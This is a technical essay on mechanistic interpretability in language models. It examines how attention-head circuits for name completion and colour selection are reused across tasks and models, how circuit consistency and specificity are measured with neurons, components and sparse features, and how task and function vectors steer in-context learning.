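The accuracy figures are less informative than they look, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to direct attention to them. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the two wrong options out of three should help with almost any multiple-choice question. The 78.1% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the parts combine. The inhibition heads are a better test, although one of them also directly lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. Merullo and colleagues judged this effect too small to explain the gain. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would be a useful control.

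Merullo and colleagues suspect that timing prevents the model from making this repair by itself. The content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use it. If so, GPT-2 Medium has a general-purpose connection from inhibition heads to mover heads but cannot give it the right input on this task.

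### How general is the routine?

Merullo and colleagues interpret the two circuits as versions of one routine for selecting among candidates in the text. On this reading, a description of the name circuit also covers most of the colour circuit. Explaining the colour circuit then requires adding only the three content-gatherer heads and the change from avoiding a repetition to following it, which takes much less description than the name circuit did.

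The researchers already understood the colour task from earlier work and picked it because its strategy resembled the one in the name circuit, which makes the result less surprising. They also traced two less similar tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the greater-than task, where the model completes a range of years, only 3 of the circuit's 18 components also belong to the name circuit and 4 to the colour circuit. In the task of recalling a country's capital, 4 of the circuit's 16 components belong to both the name and colour circuits.

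These figures are low partly because nine components in each of the two additional circuits are MLP blocks, which the path patching on the name and colour tasks did not cover. Among attention heads alone, the overlap is 3 or 4 out of 9 for greater-than and 4 out of 7 for capitals. The shared heads are of familiar types, with induction heads and a mover in the greater-than circuit and only movers in the capitals circuit. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, on prompts with conditional rules. Of the 10 mover heads from the name task, 3 were also among the late heads that route the answer, and none were among the earlier heads that test the condition.

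The 78% also depends on the threshold. Merullo and colleagues chose 2% because it was the smallest cutoff that included every head they had identified in the two circuits, and they acknowledge having no exact way to quantify overlap. In larger models, the two tasks shared fewer of the ten heads with the most direct effect on the output, with five shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The heads' functions were more stable, as five of the ten heads from the name task in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers or negative movers on the colour task.

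Even with a fixed threshold, the overlap between two circuits is an unreliable guide to whether one will work on the other's task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) ran the circuits for several tasks on one another's prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a component overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for matching a capital to its country. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Very high and very low overlaps were more informative, and the correlation between overlap and faithfulness across all pairs was 0.86.

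The inhibition heads are the biggest problem for the claim that the whole circuit is general. They are the most distinctive part of the name circuit, and they don't help the unmodified model on the colour task. The model mostly reuses matching and copying, which many tasks need. Li and Subramani later tested whether shared components are just the ones that every task requires. The 2023 evidence therefore supports reusable parts and one reusable connection better than it supports a reusable circuit.

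### Later work on the same circuit

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) later found stronger evidence for that connection in the weights of GPT-2 Small. Each head's OV matrix is a sum of 64 simpler matrices, each writing along a single direction. In the inhibition heads, one or two of the 64 were a far better match than the rest for the directions that a mover head's query reads. Deleting the best match from a single head usually weakened inhibition by 7–14%. Adding a vector along one of these directions made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were.

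The same directions matter in a third task, where the prompt lists some objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. Setting the values along three of these directions to suit the correct object's position in the list raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. As in the earlier repair, the researchers had to know the answer to choose the values. But the connection can be found in the weights without running a prompt, so the model does not assemble it for one task.

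Small changes to the original task showed that a correct list of parts can still lead to wrong predictions. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that removes repeated names and outputs the remaining one would have no name to output. GPT-2 Small still favoured "Mary", with an average margin equivalent to odds of about eight to one.

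The isolated circuit did better than the full model when the prompt contained extra copies of "Mary", which should not happen if the circuit explains the model. With one extra "Mary", the model's margin fell from 3.48 to 2.12 logits, while the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72. With two, the model's margin was 1.23 and the circuit's 3.17. The difference came from the test procedure, which isolated the circuit by cutting every path outside it, including those that carry information about the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The inhibition heads then received only information about the repeated "John", which always led to the right answer.

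Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for the altered sentences. These circuits used all 26 original heads and added 10 or 20 connections to the original 110. The model chooses between the two repeated names partly by their order. Its margin was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. One previous-token head, which attends mainly to whichever name came first, seems to be responsible for this difference. The heads therefore kept their functions in the new sentences, but the three-step summary did not carry over because it omits how strongly each repetition counts when there are two.

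By 2026, researchers treated circuit reuse as something to test in each new case. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes the GPT-2 studies to show that circuits can be reused, but warns against assuming that they will or won't be reused in another setting.

### The same tasks in other models

A catalogue of primitives would be more useful if it applied to more than one family of models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks: name completion, greater-than, continuing an ordered series, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks and so uses only about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time.

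Xu selected heads by where they attend and replaced their outputs with averages. For the task-specific selections, Xu compared the damage with that from ten random sets of heads in the same layers. The table shows the results for name completion. Accuracy is the share of prompts where the correct name is the most probable next token, and changes are in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
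|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most damaging heads to remove were previous-token heads in Pythia, inhibition heads in OLMo and mover heads in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the most important heads and type of attention pattern vary between models, so researchers have to find the circuit again in each one.

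The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the models may be more alike than they appear in the table. OLMoE's accuracy is low because function words and punctuation often outrank both names, although the right name ranks above the wrong one 99.6% of the time. Removing its inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the margin between the names from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, so inhibition heads contribute in all three models. In Pythia, removing the mover and inhibition heads together made the wrong name score higher on average, even though removing the movers alone had helped. These results seem to fit the familiar parts with different weights and backups at least as well as they fit three separate mechanisms.

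Xu also reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same leading pattern with a comparable effect, but OLMo and OLMoE come very close on the task about cities. Removing previous-token heads did the most damage in both models, and each lost about 41% of its original accuracy. In OLMoE, previous-token heads were also the most important for greater-than and for ordered series. This is evidence of reuse across tasks within one model, and differences between models do not contradict it.

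Selecting heads by attention pattern can pick out heads that harm the model's performance. In the study's task about cities, removing the five Pythia heads that best fitted the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Wang and colleagues had instead identified heads by their causal effect on the output and on one another, so some of the disagreement between models could come from the selection method.

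Xu's baseline for GPT-2 Small is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Xu reports that the model prefers the correct name only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts or the scoring must differ. The discrepancy does not affect the results for the three larger models, but Xu left GPT-2 Small out of the comparison because of its low score, and its circuit was the only one that could have served as a check on the method.

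Other comparisons had mixed results. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the known types of head accounted for a fairly steady share of the name circuit's effect at successive points in training. A larger change in architecture seems to matter more. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which is not a transformer, completes the same sentences by shifting information about each name one position forward and doing the key operations in its 39th layer.

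Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so the differences could come from architecture, training data or the random starting point. In an earlier experiment with six copies of a much smaller model, Xu found that the specific induction heads changed when only the starting point differed. Nobody has repeated that experiment at the billion-parameter scale to see whether the leading type of head changes too.

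## What six unrelated tasks have in common inside a model

Completing a name and naming a colour both involve copying a word from the prompt, so the overlap between their circuits is unsurprising. Li and Subramani compared tasks with much less in common, such as adding two numbers and answering a science question. The circuits for these tasks also overlapped at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, and removing another task's circuit usually harmed a task about as much as removing its own. At the level of single neurons, the circuits differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

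### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if those parts differ from the ones behind other tasks. They find a separate circuit Cᵢ for every example i. The task circuit S then contains each part that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

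reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

For example, suppose a small model has MLP blocks M1 to M6 and heads H1 to H20, and four examples of a task give these circuits:

| Example | Its circuit | Parts also in S | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, M2, H1, H2 | M1, M2, H1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | M1, M2, H1, H3 | M1, M2, H1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | M1, M2, H1, H4 | M1, M2, H1 | 3/4 |
| 4 | M1, M2, H5, H6 | M1, M2 | 2/4 |

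Only M1, M2 and H1 appear in at least half of the circuits, so they form S, and reuse is 69%.

Parts can recur without mattering, so the next step is to remove S and measure accuracy. But removing any three parts would probably do some harm. The comparison is therefore with a capacity-matched control, a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. In the toy model, M4, M5 and H12 would do. Necessity is the extra damage from removing the circuit:

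necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 80%, and removing the control leaves 60% while removing S leaves 20%, necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5.

The specificity gap compares the task's own circuit with those of other tasks:

gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing each other task's circuit

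Both drops are in accuracy on the same task, so it doesn't matter that some tasks are more fragile than others. In the example, removing the task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points. If removing the circuits of two other tasks, one at a time, lowers it by 50 and 40 points, the average is 45 and the gap is 60 − 45 = 15 points. A circuit that every task depends on equally could have high necessity and a gap of zero.

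### Six tasks and two sizes of part

Li and Subramani used six tasks:

- adding two two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing a sentence with the right name
- answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in the prompt
- answering multiple-choice science questions from ARC Easy
- answering harder ones from ARC Challenge

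The last three tasks share a format, so some of the tasks are more closely related than others. The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

Patching every part separately would take one run of the model per part, so the researchers estimated each part's effect from gradients. They paired each prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as another sum. A part's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the probability of the right answer. The EAP-IG method averages this estimate over five steps between the corrupted prompt and the original, while the RelP method computes it in a single step, treating the attention patterns and some other non-linear operations as fixed. The 10% of parts with the highest scores make up the example's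 circuit.

They did all this twice, once with Gemma 2 2B's 234 whole components and once with its 239,616 single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are a workable unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form on simple test sentences. However, neuron circuits leave out attention heads, which make up most of the known primitives.

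### Components recur and neurons distinguish

With EAP-IG, the median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. The table gives averages for the other two measures.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits that EAP-IG finds are consistent and important, but removing another task's circuit lowers a model's accuracy on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. The gap between the two drops is larger under RelP because of the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points, compared with close to zero in the other three models.

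For neurons, the pattern is reversed. Typically, only about one in 25 neurons in an example's circuit belongs to the task circuit. Yet removing this common set hurts performance on the task far more than removing another task's set. The neuron circuits of any two tasks had an intersection over union of at most 0.19, except those for the two sets of science questions, which reached 0.35 to 0.56. The common set depends heavily on the threshold for including a neuron. Requiring a neuron to appear in 75% of examples instead of 50% made the circuits five to ten times smaller, and no neuron appeared in every example.

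How often neurons recur also depends on how researchers choose them. *SelectInfer* (2026) selects the 40% of neurons that are most active, without testing whether they affect the answer. These selections overlapped by 59–70% between batches of prompts from the same task and by 24–26% between tasks. Some neurons therefore respond regularly to a task, but the neurons that do most to determine the answer to a particular question vary much more.

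The two attribution methods find the same broad pattern but select largely different components. Their component circuits for the same task had an intersection over union of 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of 10% of the components. This makes it hard to treat either result as the model's circuit for a task. RelP's component circuits were also barely more important than random sets of the same size.

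Circuits with different parts may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied one task, copying from a repeated sequence, and varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits looked specialized for common or rare words, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections that most word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of separate mechanisms. These circuits consist of connections between components, so the result does not show that neurons are interchangeable too.

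### Addition and sparse features

Addition is the clearest exception to the component-level result. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components instead of 10%, the addition circuit was specific to that task in most models. In Gemma 2 2B it consisted of two MLP blocks, which the other tasks' circuits rarely included. Some of the computation for arithmetic therefore seems concentrated enough to distinguish it from other tasks even at the level of whole blocks.

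The researchers also repeated the experiment with sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that describes the residual stream as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Such features should be easier to interpret than neurons, although separately trained dictionaries don't always agree on them. With EAP-IG, the results were close to those for neurons:

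| Gemma 2 2B | Components | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, as a share of the task's original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Mean reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Mean size of a task circuit | at most 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

The main advantage of sparse features was that they made the circuits about ten times smaller. Most of the increase in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Without addition, the averages would be about 10% for neurons and 13% for features. Addition therefore has units that recur across many examples, and removing them hurts addition much more than removing another task's circuit does. These results are preliminary because they come from one model, but they suggest that the trade-off between parts that recur and parts that distinguish tasks is sharper for some tasks than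 for others.

Name completion shows why a model can follow one procedure without using the same features each time. Removing the 256 features common to the name-completion examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features of each individual example made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example. We would expect this of a general copying mechanism, because it has to copy "Mary" in one sentence and "Frodo" in another. Induction works for any A and B, so a researcher who looked only for features that are active every time would miss it.

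### The 17 components that every task used

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 attention heads. Each circuit contained between 16 and 28 MLP blocks, so at least half of its blocks were in all six. Each also contained roughly 30 to 45 heads, but only three of these were in all six. Random circuits with the same numbers of heads and blocks would share about three MLP blocks and almost certainly no heads. The overlap is therefore more than chance would produce, but it consists mostly of MLP blocks, so it doesn't directly undermine the 78% overlap between two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, which counted only heads.

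Li and Subramani examined where the three common heads attend when the model is about to answer:

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

The layer 4 head is an attention sink, because most of its attention goes to the first token, which carries no information about the task. The layer 15 head looks more like a primitive. It gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in logic and 47% to the names in name completion. In all three tasks, the head could be described as reading the part of the prompt that the answer depends on, but attention alone doesn't show what it copies or whether later parts of the model use it.

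Nobody has given the 14 MLP blocks a comparable description, though some blocks clearly create conditions that other components depend on. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing only what the first MLP block adds at the start-of-text token made LLaMA3 8B's attention sinks disappear. A block with such an effect would appear in almost any task's circuit, much as many transistors in the Donkey Kong experiment were necessary for every game.

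Some of the overlap is also unavoidable because the models have few MLP blocks. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 blocks. Any two sets of that size share at least 22 blocks, an intersection over union of at least 0.85. A control set with as many MLP blocks as such a circuit must therefore overlap with it, which makes necessity hard to interpret. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains every MLP block.

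Recurring components can appear before a model can do the task. Li and Subramani measured reuse in OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, using a stricter threshold of 95% of examples. Reuse peaked at 44–67% within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens, when the model was still close to guessing on addition and the multiple-choice questions. High reuse alone therefore does not show that researchers have found the procedure for a task.

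### A dilemma for the catalogue

A catalogue of primitives needs parts that recur across tasks, and it should also help explain how the tasks differ. These results suggest that whole components recur but don't help explain the differences. If addition and science questions use nearly the same MLP blocks, we can learn little from a list of those blocks about how the model does either task. In the earlier comparison of description lengths, the catalogue would be short, but almost everything about each task would still have to be described in w (the wiring) and s (the extra description of how the listed parts act in that task).

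Neurons and sparse features distinguish tasks better, but a catalogue of them would have to grow with every new task. It might also have to grow with new examples of the same task, since different neurons matter for different examples. Such a catalogue would be closer to a full description of the model than to a short list of reusable mechanisms.

There are three main replies, and they are compatible with one another.

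#### Shared parts as general machinery

Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be desirable. A model that applies the same retrieval and binding operations to new tasks would have overlapping circuits, and the shared parts would be the primitives. On this view, it was a mistake to expect a separate circuit for each task. Tasks would differ in the information that passes through the shared parts and the order in which the model uses them.

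This is plausible for the layer 15 head, which attends to different content in each task. For the MLP blocks it is so far only a possibility. Researchers can't infer what block 7 does from the fact that every task needs it, because that could be true whether the block stores arithmetic facts, represents grammar, or merely keeps activations in a normal range. To support the reply, they would have to show that a block performs the same operation in each task, for instance by transferring its output from one task to another and predicting the effect.

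#### Several functions in one part

Superposition is a different explanation, since two tasks can depend on different features inside the same MLP block. The neuron results fit this well, because the overlap mostly disappears among individual neurons within the blocks.

A single head can also combine several functions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the matrices of heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small into separate directions and learned which ones each task needed. On name completion, a small subset of directions was enough to closely reproduce the model's original behaviour. They found that even a mover head, which has one clear function in the standard account, contains several overlapping subfunctions.

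Some functions are spread across several heads, so dividing components more finely is not always the right correction. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, trained so that on any input all but a few could be removed, in any combination, with little change to the output. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned multiple heads. Even attending to the previous token, a textbook example of what a single head does, was spread across heads. Some primitives may therefore use only part of each head but span several heads, and neither unit in the six-task comparison would isolate them. However, the model had only 67 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether such pieces both recur and distinguish tasks in larger models.

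#### The damage from removing a whole block

The specificity gap also depends on how researchers remove a part. Setting a block's output to zero deletes its information, but can also give later components an input unlike anything they received in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they replace a part's output with the constant that causes the least loss. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as zero and 33.0% as much as the average output. Since the best constant also carries no information about the prompt, the extra loss from using zero or the average must come from spoofing.

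Li and Subramani partly addressed this by repeating their experiments with averages instead of zeros. The specificity gap rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points for EAP-IG components and from 29.4 to 36.1 points for neurons, so the contrast does not depend on zero ablation. But averages can also cause considerable spoofing, and nobody has run the six-task comparison with the best constants.

Removing a block also removes any neurons in it that the model needs to produce sensible text at all. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that language abilities collapsed after changes to a handful of neurons, while masking up to 1,000 units in other parts of the MLP and attention blocks caused only mild harm. If a block contains a few of these critical neurons, removing it will ruin performance on both addition and science questions, whatever its other neurons contribute to each task.

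A less destructive test found more specificity among the components of GPT-2 Small. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared twelve tasks, several of them variants of one another. They looked for directions in the weights that mattered consistently across paraphrases of a prompt, and adjusted each component's score for its number of parameters so that MLP blocks gained no advantage from their size. They then restricted the residual stream to the directions belonging to a candidate set of components and measured how much the preference for the right answer rose.

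Nine attention heads in the first three layers raised it on all twelve tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51 logits. A set specific to name completion raised it only on that task, by 0.67 logits. Six of the seven parts that Zhang and colleagues assigned to name completion belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, including inhibition heads and mover heads. Two late heads performed most of the computation specific to comparing numbers.

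This is the best evidence that components can both recur across tasks and distinguish between them, with a general set in early layers and smaller sets for particular tasks or task families in later ones. However, the test is more likely than ablation to find task-specific components, because its directions come from the tasks themselves. The model is also much smaller and older than those Li and Subramani used. Running both tests on the same model and tasks would show how much of the dilemma comes from the model and how much from removing whole blocks.

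## Vectors that tell a model which task to perform

If a model uses many of the same components to add numbers and to complete names, its activations must differ in a way that determines which task it performs. Researchers have looked for this difference in prompts that define a task by example, such as "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". To continue with "light", a model has to infer from three pairs that it should give the opposite. In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can carry much of this information about the task. When they inserted the vector into a prompt with no examples, the model often still performed the task.

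### Extracting the vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model's work on such a prompt divides into two steps:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the transformer, S is the list of examples, and x is the query, here the word whose opposite we want. A turns the examples into a task vector θ. The second step, f, applies θ to the query without consulting the examples again. For antonyms, the test goes as follows:

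1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "plum →", and store the residual-stream vector at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ. The dummy keeps information about the real query out of it.
2. Run the model on "big →" alone, and at layer L overwrite the vector at the arrow: h(L) := θ.
3. Let the remaining layers run and check whether the output is "small".

The researchers tried this on 18 tasks, in models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Models given the vector instead of examples reached 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with only 10–20% when given neither. The vector also outweighed examples of a different task. When the prompt contained examples of giving the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted vector was for capitalizing, the model capitalized the letter 77% of the time.

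Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from attention heads, because heads are what moves information from the examples to the end of the prompt. Write a(p) for what one head adds to the residual stream at the last position of prompt p. They first averaged this over a set P of prompts for task t:

ā(t) = (1/|P|) · Σ a(p)

They then shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →", so that the prompt no longer defined a task. On the shuffled prompts they replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured the effect on the correct answer:

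effect = probability of the answer with ā(t) in place − probability without it

Suppose "light" has a probability of 5% on the shuffled prompt and 12% after the replacement. The head's effect is then 7 percentage points. Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over tasks as well as prompts, and in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the highest scores. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

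v(t) = Σ ā(t), over the ten heads

They added v(t) to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers, instead of overwriting what was there. On prompts without examples, this raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The tests included only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how often it used an ability it already had. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym, but it did so 68% of the time with the antonym vector.

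The same ten heads supply the vector for every task, and only their output changes. They attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but some of them don't behave like induction heads on other repeated text. This agrees with later ablations that distinguished function-vector heads from induction heads.

### What the vector leaves out

Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure instead of performing it. An antonym vector, for example, contains no antonyms, and adding it cannot by itself turn each word into its opposite. If adding v turned the vector for "hot" into the vector for "cold", it would also have to turn "cold" back into "hot". Adding v twice would then change nothing, so v would have to be zero. The later layers must therefore find the opposite. The vector's effect dropped sharply when the researchers inserted it in late layers,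 which supports this account, since few layers remained to carry out the task.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector simply favours a set of likely answers. When they converted the vectors directly into token probabilities, the one for capitals favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", the one for antonyms favoured words about reversal, such as "negate", and the one for translation into French gave nonsense. They then built new vectors to match the originals on their 100 most favoured tokens. The new antonym vector reached an accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. The new capitals vector came closer to the original, at 58.1% compared with 83.2%, perhaps because favouring city names already narrows the choice a great deal.

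*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this separation on 12 tasks in six newer models with seven to nine billion parameters. Nadaf computed the vector by subtracting the average residual-stream vector on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them. He also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to an intermediate layer, to check whether the correct answer was already readable without the vector. He had expected some cases in which the answer was readable but the vector failed to produce it, but this happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 others, the vector worked although the answer was not readable with the lens at any layer.

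Part of this gap may come from the measurements. Nadaf counted most answers as correct if they appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens checks only the next token. The lens is also crude, and a small neural network trained to read the activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. However, vectors that raised accuracy above 90% still converted into incoherent lists of tokens, so they were not working by directly encoding the answer's tokens. Adding the vectors worked best in early layers, between the 2nd and the 8th, whereas answers became readable only around the 28th.

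The vectors also worked best on tasks the model already did well. The correlation between accuracy without examples and accuracy with the vector was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. When the task was to name the category a thing belongs to, a vector gave 90% accuracy in one Gemma model and 9% in one Llama model. These results are no evidence that a vector can give a model a new ability, though it can select one the model already has.

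### Adding and subtracting tasks

If tasks have parts, their vectors might have corresponding parts. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks: copying the first item (Italy), giving the capital of the first item (Rome) and copying the last item (France). They then calculated a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item:

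Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

This should work if each vector is the sum of two parts, one that specifies which item to use and one that specifies what to do with it. Let f and l stand for selecting the first and last item, and c and k for copying and for giving the capital. The right-hand side is then (l + c) + (f + k) − (f + c), which equals l + k. If the two parts interact, so that the model represents "capital" differently for a last item than for a first one, the subtraction leaves an error.

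The table shows GPT-J's accuracy when it is given ten examples in the prompt, a vector extracted from examples of the combined task, or the calculated vector.

| Applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalize the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
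| Give the product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Make plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

On three tasks, the calculated vector worked better than the examples themselves. On the capitals task, GPT-J could evidently pick out the last country and recall its capital more often than it could infer the task from ten examples.

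The failures are weaker evidence against addition than they appear. For the past tense and the plural, the calculated vector recovered only about a third of the model's performance with examples, but the extracted vector did no better. The difficulty with these tasks is fitting them into a single vector, whether calculated or extracted. The calculated vector was clearly worse than the extracted one only for French.

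A larger reservation is that each of these combinations pairs choosing a word with changing it. Todd and colleagues suggest the method may work because choosing and changing could trigger separate mechanisms. None of the eight tasks applies one transformation to the result of another, and a sum would be poorly suited to that because the order of the vectors doesn't affect their sum.

Studies in other settings give some support to the idea that tasks can be combined by addition. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that in models that process both images and text, adding subtask vectors approximates the vector for a complex visual task. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, did similar arithmetic on networks' weights instead of their activations. They trained a transformer so that it could learn to alternate between any two numbers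 in a single further training step. They then took the weights of the network that alternates 1 and 5, added those for 2 and 6, and subtracted those for 2 and 5, which gave a network that alternates 1 and 6. This worked much more reliably in networks trained for rapid learning than in networks with ordinary pretraining, so how well tasks can be combined this way seems to depend on the training objective.

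### How examples combine into one vector

The vector is also formed partly by addition. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the final position attend to only one example at a time and extracted a partial vector from each, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. A weighted sum of the partial vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Inserting the sum had most of the original vector's effect. Some of this match is unavoidable, because an attention head's output is already a weighted sum over positions. It is more informative that one set of weights, fitted across many prompts, works for all the heads together.

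The weights still depend on what else is in the prompt. "B → B" could be an example of copying or of capitalizing, while "c → C" fits only capitalizing. The heads attended more to unambiguous examples, and this preference was stronger when the examples could exchange information in earlier layers. The model therefore adds the partial vectors together, but only after comparing the examples and weighting each one.

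In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use additivity to argue that task vectors are limited in what they can do. They conjecture that a task vector acts as a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the original examples. Their proofs concern simplified transformers without a softmax, which learn a matrix W from pairs of vectors with y = Wx. Such a model can estimate W by adding up the products y·xᵀ for all the examples. A single example gives only one product, a rank-one matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector.

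A matrix of rank one cannot swap two vectors unless they are equal or negatives of each other. Suppose it turns x into y and y back into x. Every output of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so y = c·x for some number c. Applying the matrix to y then gives c²·x, which must equal x, so c is either 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues therefore tested Llama-7B on prompts that mixed a task with its inverse, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →".

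| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, other direction | Mixed, ten examples | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Present to past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |

In the mixed case task, the model given the vector usually produced the right letter, but in the wrong case about half the time. Accuracy on antonyms fell much less, from 83% to 73%. The antonym task is its own inverse, and Dong and colleagues count it as the permitted swap between a vector and its negative.

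The experiment shows a real limit, but the proof is a doubtful explanation of it. Taken literally, the proof would also rule out capitalizing letters, since a matrix of rank one would put the outputs for "a" and "b" along the same line, yet the vector capitalizes 91% of letters. A more modest explanation is that on a mixed task, the model attends to the examples again after identifying the type of query. With only a vector extracted using a dummy query, it has no examples to attend to.

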